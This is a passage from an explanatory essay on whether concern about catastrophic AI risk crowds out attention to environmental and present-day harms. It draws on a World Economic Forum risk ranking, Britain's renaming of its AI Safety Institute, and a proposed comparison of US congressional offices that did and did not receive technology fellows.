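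Extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical changes to the Earth's systems took the first three places on the long-term list, so AI had not pushed the environment off it. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) describes how most environmental risks fell in the two-year ranking. But AI was only 30th in that ranking, so it can't have displaced them. The report emphasises economic conflict between states, which took first place.

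The ranking is only a rough guide to how much respondents worried about AI. The World Economic Forum asked them to estimate each risk's "likely impact (severity)", according to a copy of the survey results. They did not estimate its probability, so a severe danger can rank high even if few people expect it. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the scores are. If ten dangers have average scores between 4.5 and 4.6, a tiny change in opinion can move one of them several places. Fears about AI are also spread over several categories, because cyberattacks and misinformation, which came second in the two-year ranking, have their own entries.

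The ranking also does not show what leaders do. Someone may rate AI fifth because governments already deal with the first four dangers, or because they read a warning the week before. The people surveyed are used to thinking about global risks and may not share a finance minister's priorities.

### Looking for displaced money and staff

Britain is a better test of crowding out than any opinion survey. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias, which is the kind of narrowing the critics feared. But the same announcement created a team to study crimes that already cause harm, such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. It also came three days after Vance's speech in Paris dismissing worries about safety, so Britain may have wanted to please Washington more than to concentrate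 on extinction. Internal papers on why ministers dropped bias could settle the question.

Researchers could make a broader comparison among American congressional offices. They could compare offices that received technology fellows through the Horizon Institute, whose funder worried about catastrophic risks, with any that applied for a fellow but didn't get one. For both groups, they could count the bills, hearings and staff hours devoted to catastrophe and to present harms such as discrimination and fraud, before and after the fellows arrived. It would be good evidence of crowding out if work on catastrophe rose in the offices with fellows while work on present harms fell relative to the other offices. If work on present harms held steady or grew, the fellows would have added a subject without displacing the others.
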